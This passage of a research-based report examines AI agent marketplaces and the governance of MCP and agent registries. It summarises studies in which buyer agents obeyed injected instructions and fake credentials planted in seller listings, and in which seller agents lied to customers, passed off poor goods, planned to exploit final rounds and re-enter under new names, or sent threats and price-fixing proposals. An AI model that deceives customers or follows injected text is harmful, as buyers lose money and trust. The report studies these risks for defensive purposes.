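| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |

For GPT-5 with 100 results, Microsoft's text gives 1,400, but its chart shows about 1,100. The chart's figure fits the 44% drop that Bansal and colleagues report. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more reasoning.

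Gemini contacted far more businesses than any other model and still lost about a fifth of its welfare. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses, so more of the early offers are bad. If they are right, a crowded registry could harm buyers even when every listing is honest.

### Misleading text written by researchers

The researchers tested manipulation by adding misleading text to business descriptions. Some versions included fake credentials, such as a Michelin listing, or a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers. Another included a warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two versions used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the agent reading it. The milder one was an instruction to always choose the restaurant being advertised, and the stronger one was an emergency notice that the authorities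 had closed or were investigating its rivals.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B sent all their payments to the manipulative business under prompt injection, and GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B also paid it more when it used fake credentials or false popularity. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the stronger injection, which apparently cut its average payments to honest restaurants to 1.6 out of 3. The paper groups GPT-4.1 with the resistant models, but a caption in Microsoft's summary describes it as much more vulnerable than Gemini.

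Later work suggests that a seller does not need hidden instructions to mislead another agent. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested a single false statement about a competitor's product, written as ordinary text under the seller's own name. It succeeded in 50.7% of decisions across 13 agents, though the rate ranged from zero to almost 100% depending on the model. None of the 12 published defences they examined could distinguish such a statement from normal marketing.

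Their remedy lets a seller describe its own product, but the buyer's software deletes what the seller says about a rival's. This cut the success rate to 10.3% and changed at most 2.6% of honest choices in the two agents they tested for this. The remedy does not stop sellers from lying about their own products.

### The first offer usually wins

In another experiment, assistants could buy from three identical businesses whose offers arrived one after another. Microsoft gives these shares:

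| Model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The weakest preference for the first offer was GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The order of the search results affected the leading models' choices much less, but Qwen3-4B chose the business listed third in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches.

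Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but that ratio is imprecise. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made about 15 choices, so the ratio depends on whether the third offer won once or not at all. The preference for the first offer is clear, since an agent choosing at random would take it 12 or more times in only about one of every 3,500 sets of 15 choices.

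The customers lost nothing by taking the first offer because the businesses were identical. They would be worse off if the fastest seller had the worst product, and a seller with a poor product can easily speed up its replies.

All of these models are more than a year old. In a newer test, *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models a choice of hotels. Five small open models took the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, did so at most 81% of the time, and most of them responded to price and quality. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong bias towards the first option among AI shoppers. *PriceBench* showed the agents all the hotels at once, so it does not show whether newer models would wait for a second offer.

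### Instructed to lie, or only rewarded for it

Researchers wrote the misleading text in Magentic Marketplace, so the experiment shows what buyer agents fall for, but not whether seller agents would write such text themselves. A seller agent might deceive because someone instructs it to, because its developer trained it on successful sales, or because deception increases sales. The remedy depends on the cause. A model can learn to refuse instructions to deceive, but if the incentive alone is enough, an honest vendor's agent may still deceive buyers.

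*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a test called KnownLieBench to compare how instructions and incentives affect lying. A neutral question first confirms that the agent knows a simulated customer is owed something, such as a refund. The agent then serves that customer. In one version, the agent has a private business goal that favours refusing. In the other, it is instructed to deny the claim and give a false explanation. The table shows how often selected models lied to customers who began with little trust in them.

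| Model | Incentive only | Instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

The average across all 18 models was about 24% with the incentive and 69% with the instruction. The instructed version also included examples of lying, so the instruction alone may not explain the whole gap.

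How often a model lies when told to is a poor predictor of how often it lies without being told. MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied about equally often when told to, but only DeepSeek lied regularly without the instruction. Newer models are not always more honest. Gemini 3.5 Flash lied almost four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash under the incentive alone.

Among the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, 58% of lies to trusting customers succeeded, compared with 18% of lies to suspicious ones. The agents lied about equally often to both groups, but suspicious customers were more likely to look up the policy. A buyer agent can protect itself this way only if it has a reliable record to consult.

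### Training on sales

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the messages that simulated audiences preferred. In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for electronics sold on Amazon and was then trained on the winning ones. Deceptive pitches became more common even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

The study's headline pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase. The share of Llama's pitches that were deceptive rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised that share only to 2.41%. The same method raised Qwen's share from 0.91% to 1.43% but barely changed its sales, so deception does not consistently explain sales success.

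Training to win votes had a larger effect, raising disinformation from 5.70% to 6.97% of Qwen's campaign messages and from 5.08% to 6.41% of Llama's. On social media, the training method that also taught the models to predict the audience's reasoning raised disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts but lowered it from 7.78% to 5.53% of Llama's.

KnownLieBench also trained a few open models to favour the company and found no clear increase in lying. Training for honesty reduced lying. Training on sales can therefore increase deception, but it doesn't always, and the increases in the sales task were small. Both studies used limited training on a few models, so a company that trained a seller on years of real sales could get a different result.

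### Sellers with only an incentive

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. Each seller privately chose whether to make good or poor products and could advertise either kind as good. A seller earned $4 on a good product sold honestly, $1 on a poor one sold honestly and $6 on a poor one sold as good, and that last kind of sale left the buyer $4 worse off. When ratings were the only safeguard, an average of 45.8 out of 357 sales per run (13%) were poor products sold as good ones.

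In another version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit ($8 for a product advertised as good). A buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. Misrepresented sales fell to 14.0 out of 461.6 (3%).

The deposit works like the stakes proposed for ERC-8004 reviewers. If buyers challenge a share *q* of false claims, a seller who lies and posts the deposit expects to earn

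6 − 8*q*.

This is less than the $4 from an honest sale when *q* exceeds one quarter. Buyers also have good reason to challenge, because a successful challenge turns their $4 loss into a $3 gain.

When Lei and colleagues added messages about a price war, deposits reduced misrepresented sales only a little, to 8.0 per run from 9.8 under ratings alone. Like AgentValve, the design depends on buyers noticing when they receive a poor product.

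The seller agents in Tang and colleagues' tool market also had only an incentive to exaggerate, and how much they exaggerated again depended heavily on the model.

Agents also make false claims to their competitors. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents running rival vending-machine businesses. The agents used 13 models over 20 simulated years, and their instructions did not mention honesty or deception. The researchers classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. About 65% of the misaligned emails made false claims.

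Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. The main AI judge found no clear intent to deceive in the reasoning behind any of the 131 false-claim emails it could check, and two other judges found it in 4 of 127 and 5 of 105. The judges saw only summaries of the reasoning, so they may have missed some lies. Yet the agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records, and for 73% of them they had read those records within the previous simulated day. Requiring an agent to compare a claim with its records before sending it would catch careless errors but would not stop an agent that intends to lie.

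Li and colleagues also found no evidence that stronger models targeted weaker ones. A capability gap had an estimated effect close to zero (odds ratio 1.04). But when the two other judges classified the emails, the plausible values ran from 0.4 to 2.5, so the study could have missed a substantial effect. The recipient's behaviour was a better predictor, as an agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent it one.

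### What a simulated sale leaves out

Magentic Marketplace has no refunds, reviews or ratings, and its agents do not learn from earlier purchases. A refund would turn the −$13 in the taco example into roughly zero. Bad purchases would then do much less damage, although buyers would still lose time and someone would have to decide which refund claims were valid.

Repeat business gives sellers a reason to be honest. At Lei and colleagues' prices, a seller who cheats a customer once earns $6, while an honest seller who serves the same customer twice earns $8. Sellers lose this reason if they are about to leave the market or can return under a new name. When Lei and colleagues asked sellers in the market with ratings alone about their plans, all of them intended to exploit the final rounds, and about 63% of the responses showed an intent to re-enter with a clean record. *Agent Bazaar* (2026)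 models the related problem of Sybil sellers, which write in different styles but all pass off poor goods as better ones.

Repeat business can also protect established sellers from better newcomers. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users who tended to return to question-answering systems that had given them correct answers. Qwen3, the most accurate system, received 57.8% of the questions in the second half of the simulation if it had been available from the start, but 36.0% if it joined halfway through. A seller that wins its first customers by replying quickly or exaggerating could benefit from the same effect, at least until those customers notice the poor quality.

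Simulated sellers also face no legal liability. El and Zou point out that Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices, so a real vendor whose agent lies could face penalties. The threat is probably weaker in an open registry, where a buyer who loses a few cents has little reason to sue and may not know who the vendor is.

These studies are all simulations, so none shows that a deployed market contains agents specialised in exploiting other agents. The closest real case among the registries is the cryptocurrency-pooling skill on ClawHub, which was designed to exploit other people's agents but was not a seller agent negotiating with them.

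## The official MCP Registry: who can remove, rank or block a server

Several parties can block a real publisher, whereas nobody in these simulated markets could keep a seller out. They include the company that provides the publisher's login account, the maintainers of the official MCP Registry, and the employer of the person whose agent might use the server. The maintainers have left ranking and most screening to directories and to client programs, such as the code editors in which agents run.

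### Origins, maintainers and size

In February 2025, MCP's creators, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, asked two teams to help build a central registry: PulseMCP, which runs a directory, and the team behind the open-source agent Goose. Tadas Antanavicius of PulseMCP led the early work with Alex Hancock of the payments company Block. Toby Padilla of GitHub and Adam Jones of Anthropic later joined as maintainers. The MCP project opened the registry as a preview in September 2025.

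The largest companies have since become less prominent in the group that runs the registry. The group's April 2026 charter lists Antanavicius and Radoslav Dimitrov of the software company Stacklok as leads, with one member each from TeamSpark and Ravenmail. Jones and Padilla are now emeritus members, although the charter still lists both as maintainers. The leads can set priorities and close proposals on their own, but they need approval from MCP's core maintainers to widen the group's scope or change the specification.

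Antanavicius therefore helps run both the official registry and one of the competing directories that present its contents. This is a possible conflict of interest, though the charter reduces it by barring the registry group from ranking servers.

The registry is growing fast. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found 49,562 records on 24 October 2026, about twice as many as Afsar had counted two months earlier (*Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, 2026). Of these, 31,326 were active entries with a remote address that the researchers could test. In a random sample of 1,000 of those entries, they found publication histories for 991, of which 581 had first appeared after late August. The registry was still in preview in July, and the charter gives no target date for a finished version.

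### A catalogue that anyone may copy

The registry doesn't store the servers' code or definitions of their tools. *Same Name, Different Server* found no tool definitions in any of the version records it examined, so a publisher can change what a tool does without the change appearing in the registry.

The maintainers expect subregistries, which copy the official list and add their own selection or checks, to fill this gap. The registry's terms (Model Context Protocol, 2025) require publishers to permanently dedicate their listing details to the public domain, so anyone may copy the whole catalogue, including entries the maintainers later remove. The project also publishes a shared interface so that a client program written for one registry can read another.

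Several parties can still stand between a publisher and a user.

| Decision | Who makes it | What a refused publisher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use a name | GitHub or the domain's provider | Publish under another account or domain |
| Which entries stay in the registry | The registry's maintainers | Appeal, or rely on other directories |
| Which servers rank highly | Each directory | Seek a better place elsewhere |
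| Which catalogue a client searches by default | The client's maker | Ask users to change the setting or add the server by hand |
| Which servers employees may run | The employer | Persuade the employer |
| Whether a remote server stays online | The hosting company | Move to another host |

### Names and removals

The registry grants names automatically, but it ties each name to a GitHub account or a domain, which other companies control. If GitHub closes an account, its owner can no longer publish new versions under the old name. The registry's terms also exclude anyone under 18 and anyone barred by applicable law from using it.

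A publisher can easily get a new name, but users and directories may still know the server by the old one. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* answers "Currently, no" to whether publishers can delete a server, so the publisher can't remove the old entry either.

The registry's maintainers can remove a server by marking its entry as deleted. The entry's details usually remain available, and each directory that holds a copy decides whether to drop it. In extreme cases, such as when the description itself is unlawful, the maintainers may erase the details too.

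The removal rules give the registry's maintainers considerable discretion. The rules ban illegal content, including hacking tools, so a server for authorised security testing could be a borderline case. The rule against servers that do not function covers far more entries. More than a third of the servers in Afsar's sample never started, and the maintainers could delete one of them while leaving thousands of similar ones in place. They describe their moderation as minimal, which suggests that they rarely use this power, but selective enforcement would be hard to prove because so many entries break the rule.

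Some entries do disappear completely. When Wang and colleagues rechecked their 1,000 servers on 29 November, nine were missing from the registry, although an ordinary removal should have left their details available. The researchers did not establish who removed them or why.

A publisher who disputes a removal can open an issue on the registry's GitHub page, naming the server and explaining why it does not meet the criteria for removal. The policy sets no deadline for a reply and does not provide for an outside reviewer. The charter lists who makes which decisions, but the list does not mention removals or appeals. A publisher banned from GitHub would need another account to appeal.

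Resubmitting a removed server under a new name counts as spam under the policy. Listing it directly in other directories, which set their own rules, is safer.

### Ranking in a directory

Directories have plenty of competition, so publishers had alternatives to MCP.so despite its large share of the entries in the 2025 crawl. The 17 directories that Tang and colleagues covered in October 2026 included sites from the Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent, and smaller ones such as PulseMCP. Baidu's MCP World alone had 45,340 records.

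Users of VS Code, the code editor made by GitHub's owner, Microsoft, can install a server from GitHub's directory with one click, an advantage most other directories lack. When GitHub launched the directory in 2025, it offered a curated list sorted by stars and community activity, and promised that servers from the official registry would later appear there automatically.

GitHub's own registry was much more selective at first. It had 44 servers, according to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*. To be included, a publisher had to list its server in the official registry and then email GitHub's partnerships address. The guide gives no criteria for accepting or refusing a request. GitHub expected to let publishers add their own servers within a couple of months.

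Sorting by stars is a clear rule, but it favours servers that people already know. In the August 2026 census by *Same Name, Different Server*, the median server had one star and 7,156 had none. A good new server would therefore start near the bottom, tied with thousands of others.

Stars are also a poor guide to security. The census scanned the code of 14,353 servers for dangerous patterns and found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of warnings. The scan gave serious warnings for 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers, compared with 11.1% of all servers. But only 56% of the warnings that the researcher checked by hand were correct, so these percentages are rough estimates of risk. GitHub advises users to treat thousands of stars and a verified organisation as a strong signal. This may help them avoid impostors, but it is a weak test of the code.

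### The catalogue inside the client

Client programs are not meant to read the official registry directly, so each client's maker must choose another catalogue or let its users choose one. This gives the maker a power that the registry's maintainers have given up.

This choice matters more because of the agent finder that GitHub (2026) added to Copilot, its coding assistant, in June. A user describes a task, and the finder searches a catalogue and returns a ranked list of servers, skills and other agents. Users can point it at GitHub's curated catalogue or at a registry of their own. Its ranking determines which options the user or the agent sees first, though the finder doesn't install anything silently.

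A publisher whose server is not in GitHub's catalogue can ask users to search another one, but users must first learn that the server exists. Anyone can build a compatible catalogue using the open specification behind the finder, which Microsoft is developing with companies including Google, Nvidia and Hugging Face.

A client can also cut off servers without anyone evaluating them. MCP's July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake that older servers expect. Of the 549 servers in their sample whose protocol version Wang and colleagues could identify on 24 November, 400 (73%) responded only to the old handshake. If a popular client dropped that handshake, its users would lose access to every server that requires it.

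Publishers could avoid this by updating their software, but few had. Of 422 servers that answered only the old handshake in October and were still identifiable in November, 27 showed support for the new version by then, and 16 of those shared one domain. Wang and colleagues recommend that clients keep the old handshake as a fallback.

### Company allowlists in GitHub Copilot

An employer can block a server more firmly than a directory can. Companies that use Copilot can block servers in two ways, and the registry-based method is the weaker one.

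In November 2025 GitHub extended registry-based controls to the standard version of VS Code (GitHub, *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview*, 2025). A company sets up its own registry and gives Copilot the address. An administrator then chooses "Allow all", which lets developers run any server, or "Registry only", which blocks any server outside the company's registry (GitHub, *Restrict MCP server access to a custom registry*). "Allow all" was the default at launch.

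The block is easy to evade because Copilot matches servers only by name or identifier. According to GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company*, developers can get round it by editing a configuration file. GitHub no longer recommends this method of blocking servers.

GitHub now recommends a central settings file, which became generally available in August 2026. Administrators can allow or deny a remote server by its web address and a local one by the exact command that starts it (GitHub, *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*, 2026). They can also match by name, but GitHub warns that this is only a convenience, since users can rename servers. If Copilot can't verify a configuration, it blocks the server. A server must pass every layer of policy that applies to it.

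The company writes its own list, and GitHub does not require it to explain a refusal or hear an appeal. A blocked publisher can only persuade the company to allow its server or hope that employees use another client. In August the list applied to the Copilot app, Copilot's command-line program and VS Code. Switching clients may not help, because Anthropic offers administrators similar controls in Claude Code.

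An allowlist that matches servers by address controls where an agent connects but provides little assurance about what the server does. A publisher can change what an approved server's tools do, and the server will still pass if its address stays the same. If the publisher moves the server to a new host, the allowlist blocks it until an administrator adds the new address.

One employer that limits what its staff can install poses little threat to competition. The threat would be larger if thousands of companies copied the same approved list, because whoever wrote it would then decide which servers most office workers could use.

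### Hosting and the study of 76 servers

A company that hosts a remote server can take it offline under the company's terms of service, even if every directory still lists the server. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, a September 2026 study, tried to measure how many servers depend on the same hosts and networks. Of the 179 addresses tested, 76 accepted a connection, 56 from Smithery and 20 from the official registry.

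All 56 Smithery servers used Smithery's own hosting domain, and none of the 20 from the official registry did. Across both groups, 65 of the 76 servers (85.5%) had addresses on Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for many websites.

The study summarises this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of concentration that economists use for markets. If *sᵢ* is the share of servers on network *i*, the index is

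Σ *sᵢ*².

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the networks' squared shares, equals 1 if one network has every server and 0.1 if ten networks have equal shares. The study's threshold for high concentration is 0.25, and its result was 0.736. Cloudflare's 85.5% share accounts for 0.731 of that (0.855²).

That result depends heavily on the decision to take 150 of the 179 addresses from Smithery. If all 56 reachable Smithery servers were on Cloudflare's network, as their shared domain suggests, then nine of the 20 from the official registry were too. The other 11 were spread over five networks, three of which had three servers each and two of which had one. For the official registry alone, the index would then be

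0.45² + 3 × 0.15² + 2 × 0.05² = 0.275.

This is only just above the threshold. With 20 servers, Cloudflare's true share among official listings could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%.

The sample also has problems. The study treats 29 addresses as the official registry's entire set of remote servers, while Wang and colleagues found more than 31,000 in October 2026. It also dates its measurements to June 2025, three months before the registry opened, so at least one of its details must be wrong. An address on Cloudflare's network shows that Cloudflare receives the traffic, but the program may run elsewhere.

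The larger random sample by Wang and colleagues shows little concentration by domain. Its 1,000 entries had 685 different domains, and 110 of the entries shared a single platform's domain. The other 890 entries were spread across 684 domains, each with at least one entry, so none of those domains can have more than 207. This means the index for domains cannot exceed about 0.06. Both results could be correct, because hundreds of separately owned domains can use the same network.

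Even modest concentration in hosting can have visible effects. Unreachable servers in this sample rose from 40 in October to 119 in November, and 47 of the 119 were on a single host. If the sample is representative, that host's failure affected roughly 1,500 of the registry's remote entries. The failure may have been brief, since the researchers tested each server only once that month.

Hosts can also control who can inspect a server. Smithery puts its own login system in front of the servers it hosts, and 53 of the 56 reachable ones required a login to list their tools, compared with 10 of the 20 from the official registry. The login protects the servers from strangers, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the tools for hidden instructions.

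Publishers can move a server to a different host and keep its name in the registry. *Same Name, Different Server* found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had changed hosts this way. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the protocol does not alert users who have already installed the server, so a hijacked listing would look the same to them as a legitimate move.

### Walled gardens or a web of agents

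The wider concern is that a few companies could control how agents reach each other and then charge for access. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) describes two possible outcomes. In a "web of agents", any customer's assistant can deal with any business's agent, much as any browser can open any website. In a "walled garden", the company that provides the assistant decides which agents it may deal with.

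Rothschild and colleagues work at Microsoft, one of the companies they consider well placed to build a walled garden. The others include Apple, Google and Meta, which already have large user bases and their own assistants. Such a company could attract users with a free assistant, then restrict which businesses the assistant can reach. Businesses would have to accept the company's terms or lose those customers. The researchers compare this to app stores, and warn that dominant companies could take large profits and limit competition and innovation. As an early example, they cite the agents that Meta launched in March 2025 for business pages on Facebook and Instagram. These were free for businesses, but only users of Meta's platforms could reach them.

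Rothschild and colleagues expect advertising to matter less for getting attention, because assistants can consider far more businesses than people can. But they think strong intermediaries would very likely also make money by selling better positions in their results, so businesses would pay to influence the matching program instead of the customer.

Several features of the official MCP Registry make favouritism by its maintainers harder. Its code is open, its listings are in the public domain and anyone can use its interface. For the paper *Same Name, Different Server*, one researcher downloaded every version record in 727 requests. If the maintainers began to favour their friends, a rival could copy the catalogue and run a competing registry, though the terms would not let it claim to be the official one. The rival would also need its own engineers, because the maintainers do not support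 copies of the registry software run by others.

Someone who copies the catalogue still has to attract users. In a hypothetical case, 40% of users have the same client, and 90% of them keep its default catalogue. A server missing from that catalogue would not appear in default searches for 36% of all users, even if every other directory listed it. Openness therefore protects publishers better from the registry's maintainers than from the maker of a popular client.

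MCP clients are still less closed than an app store that controls every installation on a phone. Unless an employer forbids it, users can generally add a server by its address. Rothschild and colleagues also expect easy switching to make intermediaries compete fiercely, which would limit their fees. But if agents do most of the searching, few users will look for an address themselves, and the default catalogue will matter more.

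Many users also want someone to choose for them, because many listings are dead or, on ClawHub, malicious. Rothschild and colleagues acknowledge that a walled garden could filter out fraud, make good agents easier to find and insure customers against mistakes. A list of 44 servers may serve a busy developer better than a catalogue of almost 50,000. Curation harms competition most when users cannot easily switch curators, or when the curator sells products that compete with the ones it judges.

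Microsoft deserves the most scrutiny because it owns GitHub, makes VS Code and sells Copilot. GitHub accounts determine many of the names in the official registry, and GitHub's directory includes a server that GitHub itself publishes. However, GitHub lets Copilot customers choose another registry, and rivals can use the specification behind its agent finder.

The evidence so far shows that control is concentrated, but not that it has been abused. None of the studies discussed here documents the registry's maintainers removing a competitor's server, or GitHub refusing one to protect its own products. The closest case is the Apify developer's complaint about search rankings, but it concerned a different store and did not prove favouritism.

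Abuse would also be easier to detect in the official registry than at GitHub. Appeals against removal from the official registry are public, and a deleted entry normally stays visible, so an outsider could check whether the maintainers treat similar servers alike. If a publisher emails GitHub's partnerships address and gets no reply, there is no public record of it.

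## Decentralised registries: which powers are spread and which return

One group of maintainers can take down entries in the official MCP Registry. Three other designs try to avoid giving a single operator that much control: the NANDA Index, which began at MIT; the AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, which began at the network-equipment company Cisco; and the Agent Name Service (ANS), for which the domain seller GoDaddy built a registry. Tracing one lookup in each shows whom a buyer agent still has to depend on.

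### The NANDA Index: from a name to signed facts

Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DNS*, use the example of a translation agent whose name the buyer already knows.

1. The buyer agent sends the name to the index.
2. The index returns a short record with web addresses for the agent's details. The operator of the index signs this record so that nobody else can alter it unnoticed.
3. The buyer agent fetches the details, called AgentFacts, from the publisher's own site or a third party's. They list the agent's skills, its test results and the addresses where it runs.
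4. The buyer agent checks the signatures of the issuers who vouch for these claims, then connects.

Publishers host and update their own details, and several organisations could run linked copies of the index. But whoever runs the index a buyer uses decides whether looking up a name returns a record. A company can also list only a pointer to its own agent store, so buyers must go through the store to reach its agents. The index's short records contain little to search, so someone else has to provide search and ranking.

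Issuers decide which claims look credible. AgentFacts need a signature from an issuer approved by NANDA's trust framework or an industry's own authority, and each buyer can choose which issuers to accept. A signature proves who made a claim, but not that the claim is true. In the paper's sample record, Salesforce both provides the agent and issues its "verified" certificate.

By 2026 the design had another point of control. AI Engineer's *The Agentic Web* (2026), an account of a talk by two members of the project, describes a "message box" that receives messages before the agent does, checks the sender and filters out spam. Whoever sets the box's rules can block a buyer's request before it reaches the agent.

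### The AGNTCY directory: from a skill to a list of agents

A search of the AGNTCY directory starts with a skill instead of a name. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) gives the example of looking for an agent that summarises healthcare text, streams its output and has passed a safety evaluation.

The buyer's software uses a distributed hash table, a lookup table that many computers maintain together, to find a list of digests for the skill. Digests are codes computed from the contents of agents' records. The software fetches similar lists for healthcare, streaming and the safety evaluation, and keeps the digests that appear on all four. It then finds a registry that stores each remaining record, downloads the record and recomputes its digest. If the registry has changed anything, the digests will not match.

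This design spreads storage and publication widely, because any organisation can run a registry and the buyer does not have to trust it to leave records unaltered. But the design does not specify how to rank search results, and its sample code returns at most 50 by default. If 500 agents match, the operator of the search service can decide which 50 the buyer sees.

The people who maintain the list of skills also have some power, because the directory does not index free-form tags and an agent with an unusual ability may have no category. Organisations can publish their own categories, but these work only if buyers' software recognises them.

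If the software cannot find the list for a filter, it treats every agent as having passed, so anyone who could make the safety list unavailable would let unevaluated agents into the results.

Muscariello and colleagues expect that having to host a record for every fake entry will limit floods, and they mention stakes and rate limits as possible additions. Hosting alone is a weak barrier, since 10,000 fake records at 4 MB each take up 40 GB, which would cost $1 a month at an assumed $0.025 per GB.

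Publishers can sign their records through Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to login accounts and logs them publicly. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* acknowledges criticism that Sigstore is partly centralised, and suggests also recording signatures through ERC-8004. That would make a signature harder to erase, but it would not show whether two signers were the same person.

### The Agent Name Service: from a domain to a certificate

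Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, begin with a company's payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. The payment agent looks up the supplier's domain in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, and learns where the invoicing agent runs. It can then make up to three checks:

- that the agent has a valid web certificate
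- that the certificate matches a fingerprint published in DNS
- that the agent's registration appears in a transparency log, a public record whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed.

The supplier first has to register with a registration authority. The authority checks that the supplier controls the domain, obtains a certificate for that exact version of the agent and writes the registration to the log. Courtney and colleagues themselves call the authority and the log "chokepoints". The authority can suppress an agent, which removes it from search services that follow the log, or permanently revoke its registration. Publishers also depend on the authority for every code change, because each one requires a new registration.

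The log makes some abuse of this power visible, because a suppression or revocation leaves a public entry that the publisher can point to. The authority can still refuse a registration without leaving an entry, since it writes nothing to the log until it activates an agent.

The three checks alone do not solve the payment agent's problem. An impostor who buys a similar-looking domain controls it, and so can register it and pass all three. The payment agent needs either the supplier's correct domain in advance or evidence of the company behind a domain, such as a Legal Entity Identifier (a code for registered organisations). ANS makes this evidence optional.

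ANS has a gatekeeper for registration, although an executive at the DNS company Infoblox said it had "no gatekeeper" when the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced its plans for ANS. The description is fair for search and scoring, since anyone can read the log and build a service from it.

### What is running in late 2026

| | NANDA Index | AGNTCY directory | Agent Name Service |
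|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | Foundation for Agentic Networks | Linux Foundation project, begun by Cisco | Linux Foundation project, with a registry from GoDaddy |
| What exists | An index that takes listings from the public | Software that organisations can run themselves | GoDaddy's registry, a reference implementation and draft specifications |
| Spread among many | Hosting of agents' details, vouching for claims | Storage, publication, lookup | Search, scoring |
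| Still with few | The root index, recognition of issuers | The skill list, signing, ranking | Registration, version certificates, the log |

People without a domain can list an agent on the NANDA Index by filling in a form on the website Host39. The NANDA project belongs to the Foundation for Agentic Networks and has related research at the MIT Media Lab. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* describes a 2025 plan for a consortium to govern the index and for 15 universities to host it. Accounts of a later talk by two project members, *The Agentic Web and the Bazaar Era of AI* (Raskar and Gorskikh, 2026), don't mention the consortium or the university hosts, so there is little evidence that control of the index's root has spread.

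AGNTCY gained broader corporate backing in July 2025, when Cisco, Dell, Google Cloud, Oracle and Red Hat became its first members under the Linux Foundation (2025). Muscariello and colleagues describe working software but do not report how many organisations run it or how many agents it lists.

In November 2025 GoDaddy invited developers to get a GoDaddy key for its Agent Name Service (ANS). The project joined the Linux Foundation on 10 November 2026, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). This places the standard under a neutral organisation but does not create a second registration authority. Courtney and colleagues list a market of several authorities as future work, along with rules for fees and disputes.

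GoDaddy also has a commercial interest in the design, because every ANS agent needs a domain and GoDaddy sells domains. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* reports that competitors are pursuing the same opportunity, with proposals from Verisign, which runs .com, and Identity Digital, which says it operates more than 34 million domains. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, held a session on the subject in July but had not yet formed a working group.

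### Douceur's argument

John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* gives a theoretical reason why control tends to return to a few parties. It argues that Sybil identities are always possible without a logically central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions. Such an authority makes one set of decisions about who counts as a separate participant, even if it runs on many computers.

Douceur assumes that participants know each other only through messages on a network. His other assumptions help honest participants, because their messages always arrive and encryption works. Without an authority, a participant can accept a new identity only by testing it directly or by relying on other identities it has already accepted.

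1. **Unequal resources.** A direct test measures something scarce, such as computing power or storage, and the weakest honest participant must be able to pass it. An attacker with *ρ* times that participant's resources can pass as *ρ* participants, rounded down. If a test takes an old laptop ten seconds, an attacker with 1,000 times its computing power can answer for 1,000 identities at once.
2. **Tests at different times.** If the tests are not simultaneous, the attacker can reuse the same computer for one identity after another. Even the old laptop could pass the ten-second test 8,640 times a day.
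3. **Dishonest vouching.** Suppose a newcomer needs *q* accepted identities to vouch for it. Once attackers control *q* accepted identities, they can vouch for as many new ones as they like.
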